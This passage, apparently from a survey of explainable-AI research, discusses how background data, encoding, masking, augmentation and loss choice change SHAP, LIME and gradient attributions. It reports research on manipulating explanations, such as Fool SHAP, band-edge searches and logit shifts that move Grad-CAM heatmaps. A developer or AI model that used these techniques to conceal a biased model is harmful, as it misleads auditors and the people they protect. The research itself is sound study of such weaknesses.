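According to *RelShap* (2026), it makes little difference whether the background rows come from the training set or the full dataset, as long as the two have similar distributions. But skewed or manipulated samples can change the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues describe an attack called Fool SHAP, in which a company picks background rows that lower the score of a protected feature while keeping the sample similar to the original data.

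### Independent or conditional values

The alternative to independent draws is to fill in absent features with values that fit the known ones. If $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar S$ the rest, the two options are

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Many papers call the first marginal or interventional and the second conditional or observational. With the copied feature, knowing either column reveals the other, so the conditional value is 0.5 when neither is known and 1 when at least one is. All three models then get the scores $(0.25, 0.25)$.

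Imperfect correlation has a milder effect. Chen and colleagues simulated the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, with normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1. Independent draws give scores of $(1, 2, 3)$ however strongly the features are correlated. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, with correlation $\rho$, the conditional scores are $(1,\ 2+\rho/2,\ 3-\rho/2)$. The last two approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

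Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the copied feature to argue for independent draws. Conditional SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of 0.25 even when the model is $f = x_1$, which does not use $x_2$. They argue that explaining an algorithm means asking what happens when somebody sets its inputs. Entering a new value for $x_1$ does not change $x_2$, however closely the two are related in the world. They therefore think that independent draws, which Lundberg and Lee had treated as an approximation, were the right choice.

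*The many Shapley values for model explanation* raises a concern about fairness audits. Conditional SHAP can give a large score to a feature that the model does not use, and so lead an auditor to suspect that the model breaks a rule against using it. In a linear diabetes model that did not use seven of its ten features, the conditional scores for those seven were not zero. The paper also describes a more extreme failure when the conditional values come directly from the training rows. If each of a person's values is unique in the data, knowing any one of them leaves only that person's row, so all features get equal scores whatever the model does. Tiny amounts of noise in continuous columns are enough to cause this. Averaging over similar rows helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

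The main objection to independent draws is that they can feed the model impossible combinations of values, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. Patel cites a 2020 demonstration by Slack and colleagues that a dishonest developer can exploit this to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional values for risk management because independent draws can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

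Credit for an unused feature can also be informative. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit because it was correlated with features in the model. Such credit could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a protected feature its developers removed, though Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies for the removed feature.

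They conclude that the choice depends on whether the scores should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". To illustrate the first, they used a loan model, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score and set up to ten of them to the average, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the ranking from independent draws. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the score from independent draws is exactly the change in output when a feature moves to or from its average.

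Their second example is more informative. It used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. For a Lasso model, conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than independent scores did. However, independent scores for an Elastic Net model did about as well, because that model had spread its weights across correlated genes. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

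Independent draws seem the better starting point for a rejected applicant who asks about one bank's model, because they do not credit columns that the model ignores. Conditional values suit a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome, but they are harder to estimate because they require a distribution for the missing features given every possible set of known ones. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of SHAP using the same models, data and computing budget. A fast network trained to predict the scores matched the top feature from a slower calculation 80% of the time for independent draws, but only 63% of the time for conditional ones.

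In the same study, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with the different explanations. No definition reliably improved their accuracy, but conditional scores made them more confident. The odds of reporting higher confidence were about 1.6 times the odds without an explanation.

Researchers disagree about which definition is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats conditional values as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes independent draws as the default in widely used software. The term "SHAP values" is therefore ambiguous when a paper does not name the definition it uses.

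### Noise and correlation in tree models

Random forests show how a training algorithm can divide credit between correlated features without any change in accuracy. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated 24 datasets with two features and 1,000 rows each. They varied the correlation between the features and the share of labels they flipped at random. In half of the datasets the label depended only on $x_1$. The importance scores below come from the models themselves, which add up how much the splits on each feature improve the separation of the classes. They are for the datasets without noise:

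| Correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Single tree: share of $x_2$ | Forest: share of $x_2$ | Accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 100% |

The single tree behaves like $f = x_1$, while the forest behaves increasingly like the average of the two columns. This is probably because each split in a forest can usually use only a random subset of the features, so some splits have to use $x_2$.

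Noise affected the scores less predictably. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the single tree still gave $x_1$ at least 97% of the credit. With half flipped, the labels carried no information about the features, and the tree split the credit arbitrarily, giving all of it to $x_2$ in one dataset. Because the shares always add up to 1, they look just as reliable when the model has learned nothing, a problem that checking its accuracy first would catch.

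Ayad and colleagues also tested six post-hoc methods. LIME and a similar method were the least affected by noise and correlation, but they assigned the two features comparable importance even when only one determined the label. Tree Interpreter, which follows a prediction down the branches of each tree, was the most sensitive to noise. Three versions of SHAP largely agreed but were the furthest from the reference scores.

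That last result depends on a debatable definition of true importance. When only $x_1$ determines the label, Ayad and colleagues set the true importance of $x_2$ equal to its correlation with $x_1$. A score of zero for a feature that the tree never uses then counts as an error, although it is correct by the "true to the model" standard. Their data also had only two features, so the comparison is weak grounds for choosing a method for real tabular data.

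### Grouping values into bands

Developers often replace exact ages with bands, or merge small categories into larger ones. Hwang, Bell and colleagues studied both practices on US census data from Virginia. When they retrained an income model on banded ages, age moved by up to 20 places in the SHAP rankings for some people. Shifts that large were possible only because one-hot encoding had turned eight features into a much longer list. Age generally became more important as the number of bands grew. This may accurately reflect how the models used age, since a model that sees only a few broad bands has less age information to use. The retrained models could also differ for other reasons, such as random variation in training.

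The more troubling experiments kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP. For one person, grouping ages into 12 bands cut the score of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first place to fifth. An unusual age can fall in a common band. Hwang, Bell and colleagues then searched for band edges that would make age look as unimportant as possible, as a company might do before an audit. Merging the White and Black categories also reduced the importance of race to nearly zero in a model of public health insurance. The paper is inconsistent about this part. It describes the model as fixed in the experiments, but its formal definition of the attack uses a model trained on the altered feature.

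The claim that such attacks have minimal impact on predictions is also too strong in some cases. The paper measures fidelity as the share of explanations whose scores add up to the original predicted class. SHAP scores add up to the output they explain, so a mismatch means that the banding changed the prediction. In the income data, using two age bands changed the prediction for about 11% of people, and using seven changed it for about 5%.

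Patel's study, from November 2026, separates these effects more carefully by recording how often predictions change and how much explanations vary between reruns. Patel trained a forest of 200 trees on UCI Adult, a 1994 US census dataset, to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. With the forest frozen, Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. The bands had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. The table breaks down the results for the 120 people by type of band, with the typical shift in the score of age as a multiple of each method's noise floor:

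| Age bands | Predicted class changed | SHAP shift | LIME shift | Large SHAP shift, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 59.4 | 3.23 | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 9.1 | 0.59 | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 3.4 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 1.7% | 17.0 | 1.15 | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 3.3% | 9.9 | 0.99 | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.8% | 2.4 | 0.10 | 45% |

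An ordinary check of the model's performance would have shown almost no difference between exact ages and age bands. The chance that the model ranked a random high earner above a random low earner was 91.4% with exact ages and at least 90.9% with bands.

"Large" in the last column means larger than 95% of the shifts between repeated runs of SHAP, which vary so little that even a small shift can count as large. With three equal-width bands, the typical shift was about two percentage points of predicted probability. This could matter to someone comparing the influence of age and occupation, even though the ranking of features barely changed. With ten bands, the typical shift was about 0.1 percentage points.

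Patel also proved that the shifts do not come from SHAP alone. Let $q$ be the function that replaces an age with its band's midpoint, and $B$ the background data. Kernel SHAP builds each query by combining some of the person's values with the remaining values from a background row. Rounding the age before or after this step gives the same row, so

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(f \circ q,\ x,\ B) = \mathrm{SHAP}(f,\ q(x),\ q(B)).$$

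Adding the bands is the same as explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, against a background with rounded ages. With three equal-width bands, everyone younger than about 41 is given an age of 29.2. The explanation for a 20-year-old then describes, perhaps accurately, how the model treats someone aged 29.2. Freezing the model therefore does not isolate the effect of encoding on the explanation method, because the model still receives a different input.

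This equality does not hold for LIME, which varies the exact ages and fits a straight line to outputs that jump at the edges of the bands. The line may smooth out those jumps, which would explain why LIME's scores moved less. The difference may also arise because SHAP scores must add up to the model's output and so reflect any change in it, while LIME's line can absorb the change in its intercept. LIME's scores also vary more between runs, which may hide a real effect. Patel's experiment cannot separate these explanations, so LIME's smaller response is not evidence that it is more reliable.

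The study covers one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so its numbers may not carry over to others. Patel also retrained a forest on banded ages and explained its predictions for 60 people. The shift in SHAP's score for age, as a share of all the scores, was about twice as large as with the frozen model and five bands, but this comparison mixes the effects of the new encoding with those of retraining. LIME's software also sorts continuous features into four bands by default. Patel turned this setting off, but someone who leaves it on gets an explanation of banded ages even if the model uses exact ones.

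## Training on masked or mixed inputs

Developers also decide whether to train a model on incomplete or blended examples. If the model is trained only on complete examples, its arbitrary responses to missing features can dominate the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce.

Suppose a network computes the following score for the class "dog":

$$f(x) = s(x) - \sum_{i \in B(x)} c_i .$$

Here $s(x)$ is a sensible score based on the visible parts of the dog, $B(x)$ is the set of patches that are completely black, and each $c_i$ is some number. If no training photograph has a completely black patch, the sum is zero throughout training and the values of $c_i$ don't affect the loss. Blacking out patch $i$ lowers the output by the drop in $s$ plus $c_i$. If hiding the snout lowers $s$ by 0.4 and its $c_i$ is 0.1, the snout scores 0.5. A patch of grass with no effect on $s$ but a $c_i$ of 0.9 scores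 0.9. Both scores correctly describe how $f$ responds to black patches, but they are a poor guide to how it classifies ordinary photographs.

The 2026 paper by Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs separates these two properties, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance. Validity requires that training included the altered states the intervention produces, or explicitly regularised the model for them. When the intervention edits a concept inside the model, validity means the edited value stays within the range observed for that concept. The scores for the snout and the grass meet the agreement requirement perfectly but fail the validity requirement.

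### What happens when patches go black

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" and compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and converts each patch into a vector called a token, so Jain and colleagues could remove a patch by dropping its token. The convolutional network needed a complete grid of pixels, so they replaced its missing patches with black squares. Both models were trained with only random crops and horizontal flips, so heavier augmentation does not explain the difference between them.

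The main test used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels, either at random or in order of salience. As patches went black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content. They changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. ViT-S often kept its original prediction with large parts of the image missing, and when its prediction changed, it tended to pick a related class.

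Other fill colours gave similar results for ResNet-50. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred region still reveals some of its content. Jain and colleagues also found the bias in other convolutional networks and with other patch sizes, although it was weaker for very large patches.

To see how this affected explanations, they ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each image and eight different fill colours. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how much the top-ranked patches overlapped. The ResNet-50 explanations agreed with each other barely more than random ones did. The ViT-S explanations agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens involves no fill colour, so their agreement is not evidence of fidelity.

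They also removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. ResNet-50's own explanations did no better than random ones, explanations of the transformer, or explanations of a second ResNet-50 trained with another seed. For ViT-S, its own explanations worked best, followed by those of a second ViT-S. The ResNet-50 result is limited evidence against LIME because the test also blacks out patches, so the bias could hide a difference between good and bad explanations. The disagreement between explanations made with different fill colours is better evidence that they were unreliable.

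Dropping tokens does not strictly meet the validity condition either, because the original ViT-S was trained on complete images. Jain and colleagues checked whether this mattered by training another ViT-S with half the patches removed, and it behaved much like the original. A model can therefore respond sensibly to an alteration it never saw in training, but researchers need to test whether it does.

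### Later evidence from medical models

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows that using a transformer is not enough to avoid the problem. In one example, a vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. This fits the 2022 study by Jain and colleagues, including Wong, which found that black patches affected ViT-S less than they affected ResNet-50 but more than dropping tokens did.

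The newer study measures the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{masked}}(c)}{p_{\text{complete}}(c)} .$$

If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. A bias of zero means only that the model predicts each class equally often on complete and masked scans, so a model that mistook tumours for healthy tissue as often as healthy tissue for tumours would score zero.

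Sridhar and colleagues tested models on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. Fine-tuning on randomly masked inputs reduced the bias to 0.0007 for brain scans, but it was still 0.17 and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical questions. XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, accepts missing values directly, but that doesn't mean it has learned what to predict without them. Using this feature seemed to make the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets.

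To reduce missingness bias, Sridhar and colleagues leave the model frozen and add a linear correction, $Wz + b$, to its logits $z$. They fit the correction so that the prediction on a masked input matches the prediction on the complete one. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did, without harming accuracy on complete inputs. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial problem of the output rather than a deep fault in the model.

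That conclusion seems too broad, because a linear correction can undo a general lean towards "healthy" but cannot restore evidence that the network failed to extract from a masked scan. The correction also needs $m^2 + m$ parameters for $m$ classes, which is 6 for two classes but more than a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler correction when there are many classes. They also report better sufficiency for LIME and SHAP on brain scans, but part of that improvement may come from the fitting, because sufficiency measures how well a model keeps its prediction when features are missing, and the correction is fitted for the same purpose.

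### Masking during training

Training on masked inputs is the more direct remedy. In the dog example, black patches would now appear in photographs of every class, so large values of $c_i$ would cause errors and training would push them towards zero. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions became much steadier. Its own LIME explanations also outperformed random explanations, explanations of the transformer and explanations of a second ResNet-50.

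Masked training also determines what it means for a feature to be absent. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) considers a model that is given the masked input and told which features are missing. If the masks are random and independent of the input, the best prediction under standard losses is the average of the full-input predictions over the values that the missing features could have, given the known ones. A model trained this way therefore approximates the conditional values that some versions of SHAP need a separate method to estimate.

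For the lender with two identical columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a model trained well on masked rows makes the same prediction from either column alone. SHAP with the trained mask therefore splits the credit equally, as conditional values do. The usual objection to conditional values is that they credit columns the model doesn't use. That objection is weaker here because the model does use $x_2$ when $x_1$ is missing. But the model might still not use $x_2$ on complete applications, so an auditor would have to decide which case matters.

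*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) applied masked training to text, using RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Such models usually train with only 12% or 15% of the words masked, while a deletion test may mask all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model lose the ability to handle masked words. The paper's procedure leaves half of each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, it picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the words at random.

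Masked fine-tuning was tested on 16 classification datasets with five random seeds each. With every word masked, a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning reached this baseline, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

Training on random masks does not guarantee that a model will behave sensibly when an explanation determines what is masked. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested statistically whether such inputs produced unusual internal activations compared with randomly masked validation texts. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing means that the test found no sign of a problem, but it does not prove that there is none.

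With these models, they could measure fidelity without retraining for each explanation method. They masked the 10% of words an explanation ranked highest, recomputed the explanation, masked another 10%, and continued until every word was masked. The table gives the average gap in performance, in percentage points, between this procedure and random masking. A higher value is better, and a negative value means the explanation did worse than a random ranking. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2 contains questions about short artificial stories.

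| Explanation method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size only | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, size only | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Masking one word at a time, size only | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, with sign | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, with sign | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one word at a time, with sign | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

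Methods that keep the sign have an advantage because they can remove only the words that support the correct answer, which pushes the model towards a wrong one. Among methods that treat the sign the same way, those that mask words did best on SST2. Madsen and colleagues describe masking methods as consistently the most faithful, but integrated gradients did equally well on bAbI-2. The comparison also favours masking methods, since the test itself masks words. The search in the last row goes further and optimises the test score directly. With the paper's setting, it could need up to about 100,000 runs of the model for a text of 100 words.

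The experiment does not show directly that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. Madsen and colleagues considered the test's results invalid for ordinary models, so they did not run it on them. Their scores were higher than those in an earlier study based on retraining, for example 40% of the ideal score instead of 26% for plain gradients on SST2. But both the model and the test had changed, and either could explain the increase. The clearer benefit is that developers can measure fidelity on the model they release.

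Averaged over the datasets, this training did not lower performance on complete texts compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it took roughly twice as many epochs, or passes through the data. Masking every training example did lower performance and often made training unstable, so leaving half of each batch complete seems important. Even then, up to three of five runs of the larger model were unstable on some of the artificial story datasets. These results come from text classifiers whose pretraining already included a mask symbol, so they are weak evidence about how much masking would reduce accuracy in image networks trained from scratch.

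### Mixup and CutMix

Developers of image networks often blend training examples to improve accuracy, with no thought of explanations. Mixup averages two images $x_a$ and $x_b$ and their labels $y_a$ and $y_b$:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)y_b .$$

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and sets $\lambda$ to the fraction of the second image that remains uncovered. If a piece of a cat photograph covers 30% of a dog photograph, the label becomes 70% dog and 30% cat.

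Neither method makes blacking out patches a valid intervention, because the replacement pixels come from real images. CutMix might still make a network more tolerant of hidden regions. But it sets labels by area, so the "dog" label falls to 70% even if the pasted rectangle covers only grass and the dog is still fully visible. A network that learned this rule exactly would treat the grass as evidence for "dog", and a faithful explanation would have to highlight it.

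Park, Yun and Chun, in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, prove that every mixing strategy acts as a pixel-level penalty and as a penalty on the weights of the first layer. This is a plausible reason for gradient explanations to change, since they consist of derivatives with respect to pixels. *FMix* (2020) reports that Mixup distorts the functions networks learn, and that CutMix does so less. On its measure of how much early features contribute to the output, an ordinary network scored 146, a Mixup network 162 and a CutMix network 131. These results concern the networks themselves, so they do not show whether explanations became better or worse.

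*CutMix* (2019) cites earlier findings that erasing random regions of training images improves localisation, because the network relies on the whole object instead of just its most distinctive parts. But a comparison of image networks trained with different augmentations found that mixing images made the networks less interpretable. CutMix and SaliencyMix, a variant that pastes in the most eye-catching region, did especially badly. The comparison scored agreement with people, faithfulness to the model and the number of recognisable concepts inside the network.

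Some of these measures can move in opposite directions even when every explanation is correct. Suppose a dog fills four equal patches. An ordinary network gets its full score of 1 from the head alone, while a network trained with CutMix gets 0.25 from each patch. A correct map therefore covers a quarter of the dog for the first network and all of it for the second. Localisation rises from 0.25 to 1 if it is measured as overlap with a box around the dog, but stays at 1 if it is measured as the share of the attribution inside the box.

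A deletion test would rank the two networks in the opposite order. Removing the head first eliminates the ordinary network's whole score, so its average drop over the four steps is 1. The CutMix network loses another 0.25 at each step, so its average drop is 0.625. Using more of the object could therefore give the CutMix network both better localisation and worse deletion scores.

This does not fully reconcile the findings, because agreement with people's markings is similar to localisation and by that argument should have improved too. The result may depend on whether people marked the whole object or only the parts they found most telling. The count of recognisable concepts is a separate property, since it describes the network's internal units rather than an explanation of one prediction. A developer who needs heatmaps that cover whole objects therefore has some reason to try CutMix, but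 neither set of findings is good evidence that CutMix makes explanations more or less faithful.

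## How the loss function changes attributions

Even with the training examples fixed, a developer still has to choose a loss, and the most common loss for classifiers leaves part of the network's output undetermined. Most classifiers turn their logits $z_c$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

and train with cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p_c$ for the correct class $c$. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. But gradient maps and Grad-CAM usually explain a single logit, and that explanation can change completely.

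### Two classifiers with the same predictions

Suppose the last layer of a network receives two features with values $(2, 1)$ and computes one logit for "cat" and one for "dog". The second classifier below is the first with $(-1, 3)$ added to both weight vectors:

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cat weights | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Dog weights | (0, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| Logits for cat and dog | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
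| Probability of cat | 73% | 73% |
| Contributions to cat's logit | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Contributions to cat minus dog | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

For any input $(x_1, x_2)$, the change adds $-x_1 + 3x_2$ to both logits, so the two classifiers produce the same probabilities on every input. But cat's logit depends only on the first feature in one classifier and only on the second feature in the other. Both sets of contributions are exact. Gradients depend only on the function being explained, and cat's logit is a different function in each classifier.

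The loss alone does not determine which version a developer gets. If $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is $(p_c - t_c)$ times the features. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never moves the average of the class weight vectors from its random starting point. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, pulls this average towards zero. In the example, an average of zero would give cat the weights $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the contributions $(1, -0.5)$, which are half the difference between cat and dog.

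Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this amount can be any function of the input. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this fact to manipulate Grad-CAM. They took VGG19, a standard image network, and added ten times the summed activations in the top-left cell of its last pooling layer to every logit. Grad-CAM's heatmap for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the top-left corner. When they computed Grad-CAM from the probability instead of the logit, the original and altered models gave the same heatmap. They showed only a few images, but the two models' probabilities are the same for every input, so no test of the model's predictions would reveal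 the alteration.

Logit gradients usually look sensible, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because each logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient shows what would make the image more typical. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a penalty that brought this implicit measure closer to the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2% with the main setting. Weakening the match made the maps less structured and less explanatory. If they are right, a clear outline of a cat may show what the network has learned about cats in general rather than why it chose "cat" over "dog".

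### Explaining a difference or a probability

Explaining cat minus dog removes the problem because the shared amount cancels. For more than two classes, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, subtract a weighted average of the explanations for the other classes:

$$\phi^{t}_{\text{contrast}} = \phi^{t} - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\,\phi^{s}, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}.$$

Here $t$ is the class being explained, and more likely alternatives get more weight. For gradient methods, this is the same as explaining the probability $p_t$, apart from a factor of $p_t(1-p_t)$. The factor does not change the relative sizes of the scores within one map, but it falls from about 0.2 when $p_t$ is 0.73 to 0.001 when $p_t$ is 0.999, so raw scores from different images are hard to compare.

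The result of a deletion test also depends on whether it measures logits or probabilities. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the logit for cat by 2 in the first classifier and doesn't change it in the second, but it lowers the probability of cat from 73% to 27% in both. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend running these tests with probabilities or accuracy.

Wang and Wang tested their method on photographs of 200 bird species, using a version of Grad-CAM that keeps negative values. They selected photographs in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%, then blurred everything except the regions marked as evidence against that species. This should have lowered the species' share of the top two probabilities, which started at 29%. The share rose to 42% with maps of the logit and fell to 14% with contrastive maps.

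Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and got 40% and 20%. They had to correct an equation and a reported setting in another of the paper's experiments, and their heatmaps looked different from the originals, but they reproduced the main result. The test measures a relative probability, which is also what the contrastive maps explain. The result is good evidence that contrastive maps better answer "why this species and not that one?", but it does not show that the other maps misdescribe the logit.

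Wang and Wang found that contrastive maps were worse at locating the object than explanations of the logit. A bird's body may raise the logits of both species, in which case subtracting one explanation from the other removes most of the body from the map. A user who wants to check that the network used the bird at all may prefer to explain the logit, provided that something has fixed the shared amount.

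### Retraining only the classification layer

Binary cross-entropy fixes it during training. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and passes each logit through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an image of a cat, the loss in the example is

$$-\ln \sigma(z_{\text{cat}}) - \ln\bigl(1 - \sigma(z_{\text{dog}})\bigr),$$

which is 1.44 for the first classifier and 2.18 for the second. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.31 for both. Raising every logit now has a cost, because the logits of the wrong classes rise too. The outputs also change meaning, since the class probabilities no longer have to sum to 1.

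Gairola and colleagues built two classification layers that differed only by a shared shift and so made identical predictions. LRP heatmaps for the same class scored 65.7% on the grid pointing game with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

They then took ResNet-50 networks with different kinds of pretraining, froze everything except the classification layer, and trained that layer on ImageNet with each loss. MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO are pretraining methods that use images without labels, and CLIP uses images with captions. The table shows the grid pointing scores for LRP:

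| Pretraining | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| Labelled images | 9% | 32% |

The grids had nine images, so a heatmap spread evenly over the grid would score 11%. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for DINO, MoCo v2, BYOL and the network pretrained on labels. Integrated gradients and LIME also localised better with binary cross-entropy. The built-in explanations of networks with B-cos layers, which push weights to align with their inputs, improved too. With DINO pretraining, their localisation score rose from 43% to 80%.

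The improvement was not universal. On conventional ResNet-50 networks, Grad-CAM and input-times-gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, improved consistently only with label-based pretraining. Gairola and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to noisy gradients in conventional networks and to Grad-CAM's tendency to highlight the background in networks pretrained without labels. Stacking two or three conventional classification layers raised accuracy but often lowered the grid score.

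Gairola and colleagues conclude that explanations depend more on how the classification layer is trained than on pretraining. Their LRP scores only partly support this. Changing the loss raised the score by 18 to 40 points, but scores with cross-entropy alone ranged from 9% to 52% depending on the pretraining. Each model was also tested on grids of the images it classified most confidently, so the comparisons do not use exactly the same images.

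They hypothesize that the shared shift explains why binary cross-entropy helped. This is plausible, especially because they trained these layers without weight decay, so no penalty pulled the average weights towards zero. But the new loss can also change the weights in other ways. A direct test would be to subtract the average weight vector from each class's weight vector in the layer trained with cross-entropy. This wouldn't change any predictions, so any improvement in the heatmaps would come from removing the shift.

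### What better localisation shows

Gairola and colleagues treat the grid pointing game as partly a test of fidelity, because the evidence for a class should lie in the cell that contains it. This argument has limits, because two of their own layers made the same predictions and were explained with the same method, yet one scored more than five times as high as the other. The scores differed because the method had to explain different logits for each layer, even though those logits give the same predictions. A heatmap can therefore score low because it is a poor guide to the prediction, even if it describes the logit well.

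Binary cross-entropy seems to make single-logit maps easier to interpret, but this does not establish that the maps have higher fidelity. The deletion results are less consistent than the localisation results. When Gairola and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, predictions were consistently steadier with binary cross-entropy for LRP maps of conventional networks, but results for the other methods were mixed.

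In a medical study, another change to the loss improved localization without consistently improving faithfulness. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares ResNet-50 brain tumour classifiers trained with and without an extra loss term that rewards Grad-CAM maps for moving with the scan when it is flipped or cropped. With the term, the map's highest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans instead of 27%. Of three faithfulness scores, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the third stayed at 0.57.

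These results come from one dataset and one training seed, and the differences in fidelity are small compared with the variation between groups of patients. Akter and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can identify the tumour types in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour. A faithful map of such a model could localise the tumour badly, as with the boats recognised by the water around them.

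### Contrastive losses

Some losses do not use logits. A supervised contrastive loss trains a network to turn each image into a vector, placing images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. The triplet loss does this with three images at a time, pulling one image towards another of the same class and pushing it away from an image of a different class.

Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared both with cross-entropy, training five networks for each loss and dataset. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs in 50 classes with outlines of the objects. After contrastive training, they froze the network and added a linear classifier so that Grad-CAM had a logit to explain. The table gives the average results for Grad-CAM:

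| Dataset and measure | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 95.3% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10: deletion (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10: similarity after noise (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet-S50: accuracy | 89.2% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-S50: deletion (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet-S50: similarity after noise (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
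| ImageNet-S50: similarity between classes (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

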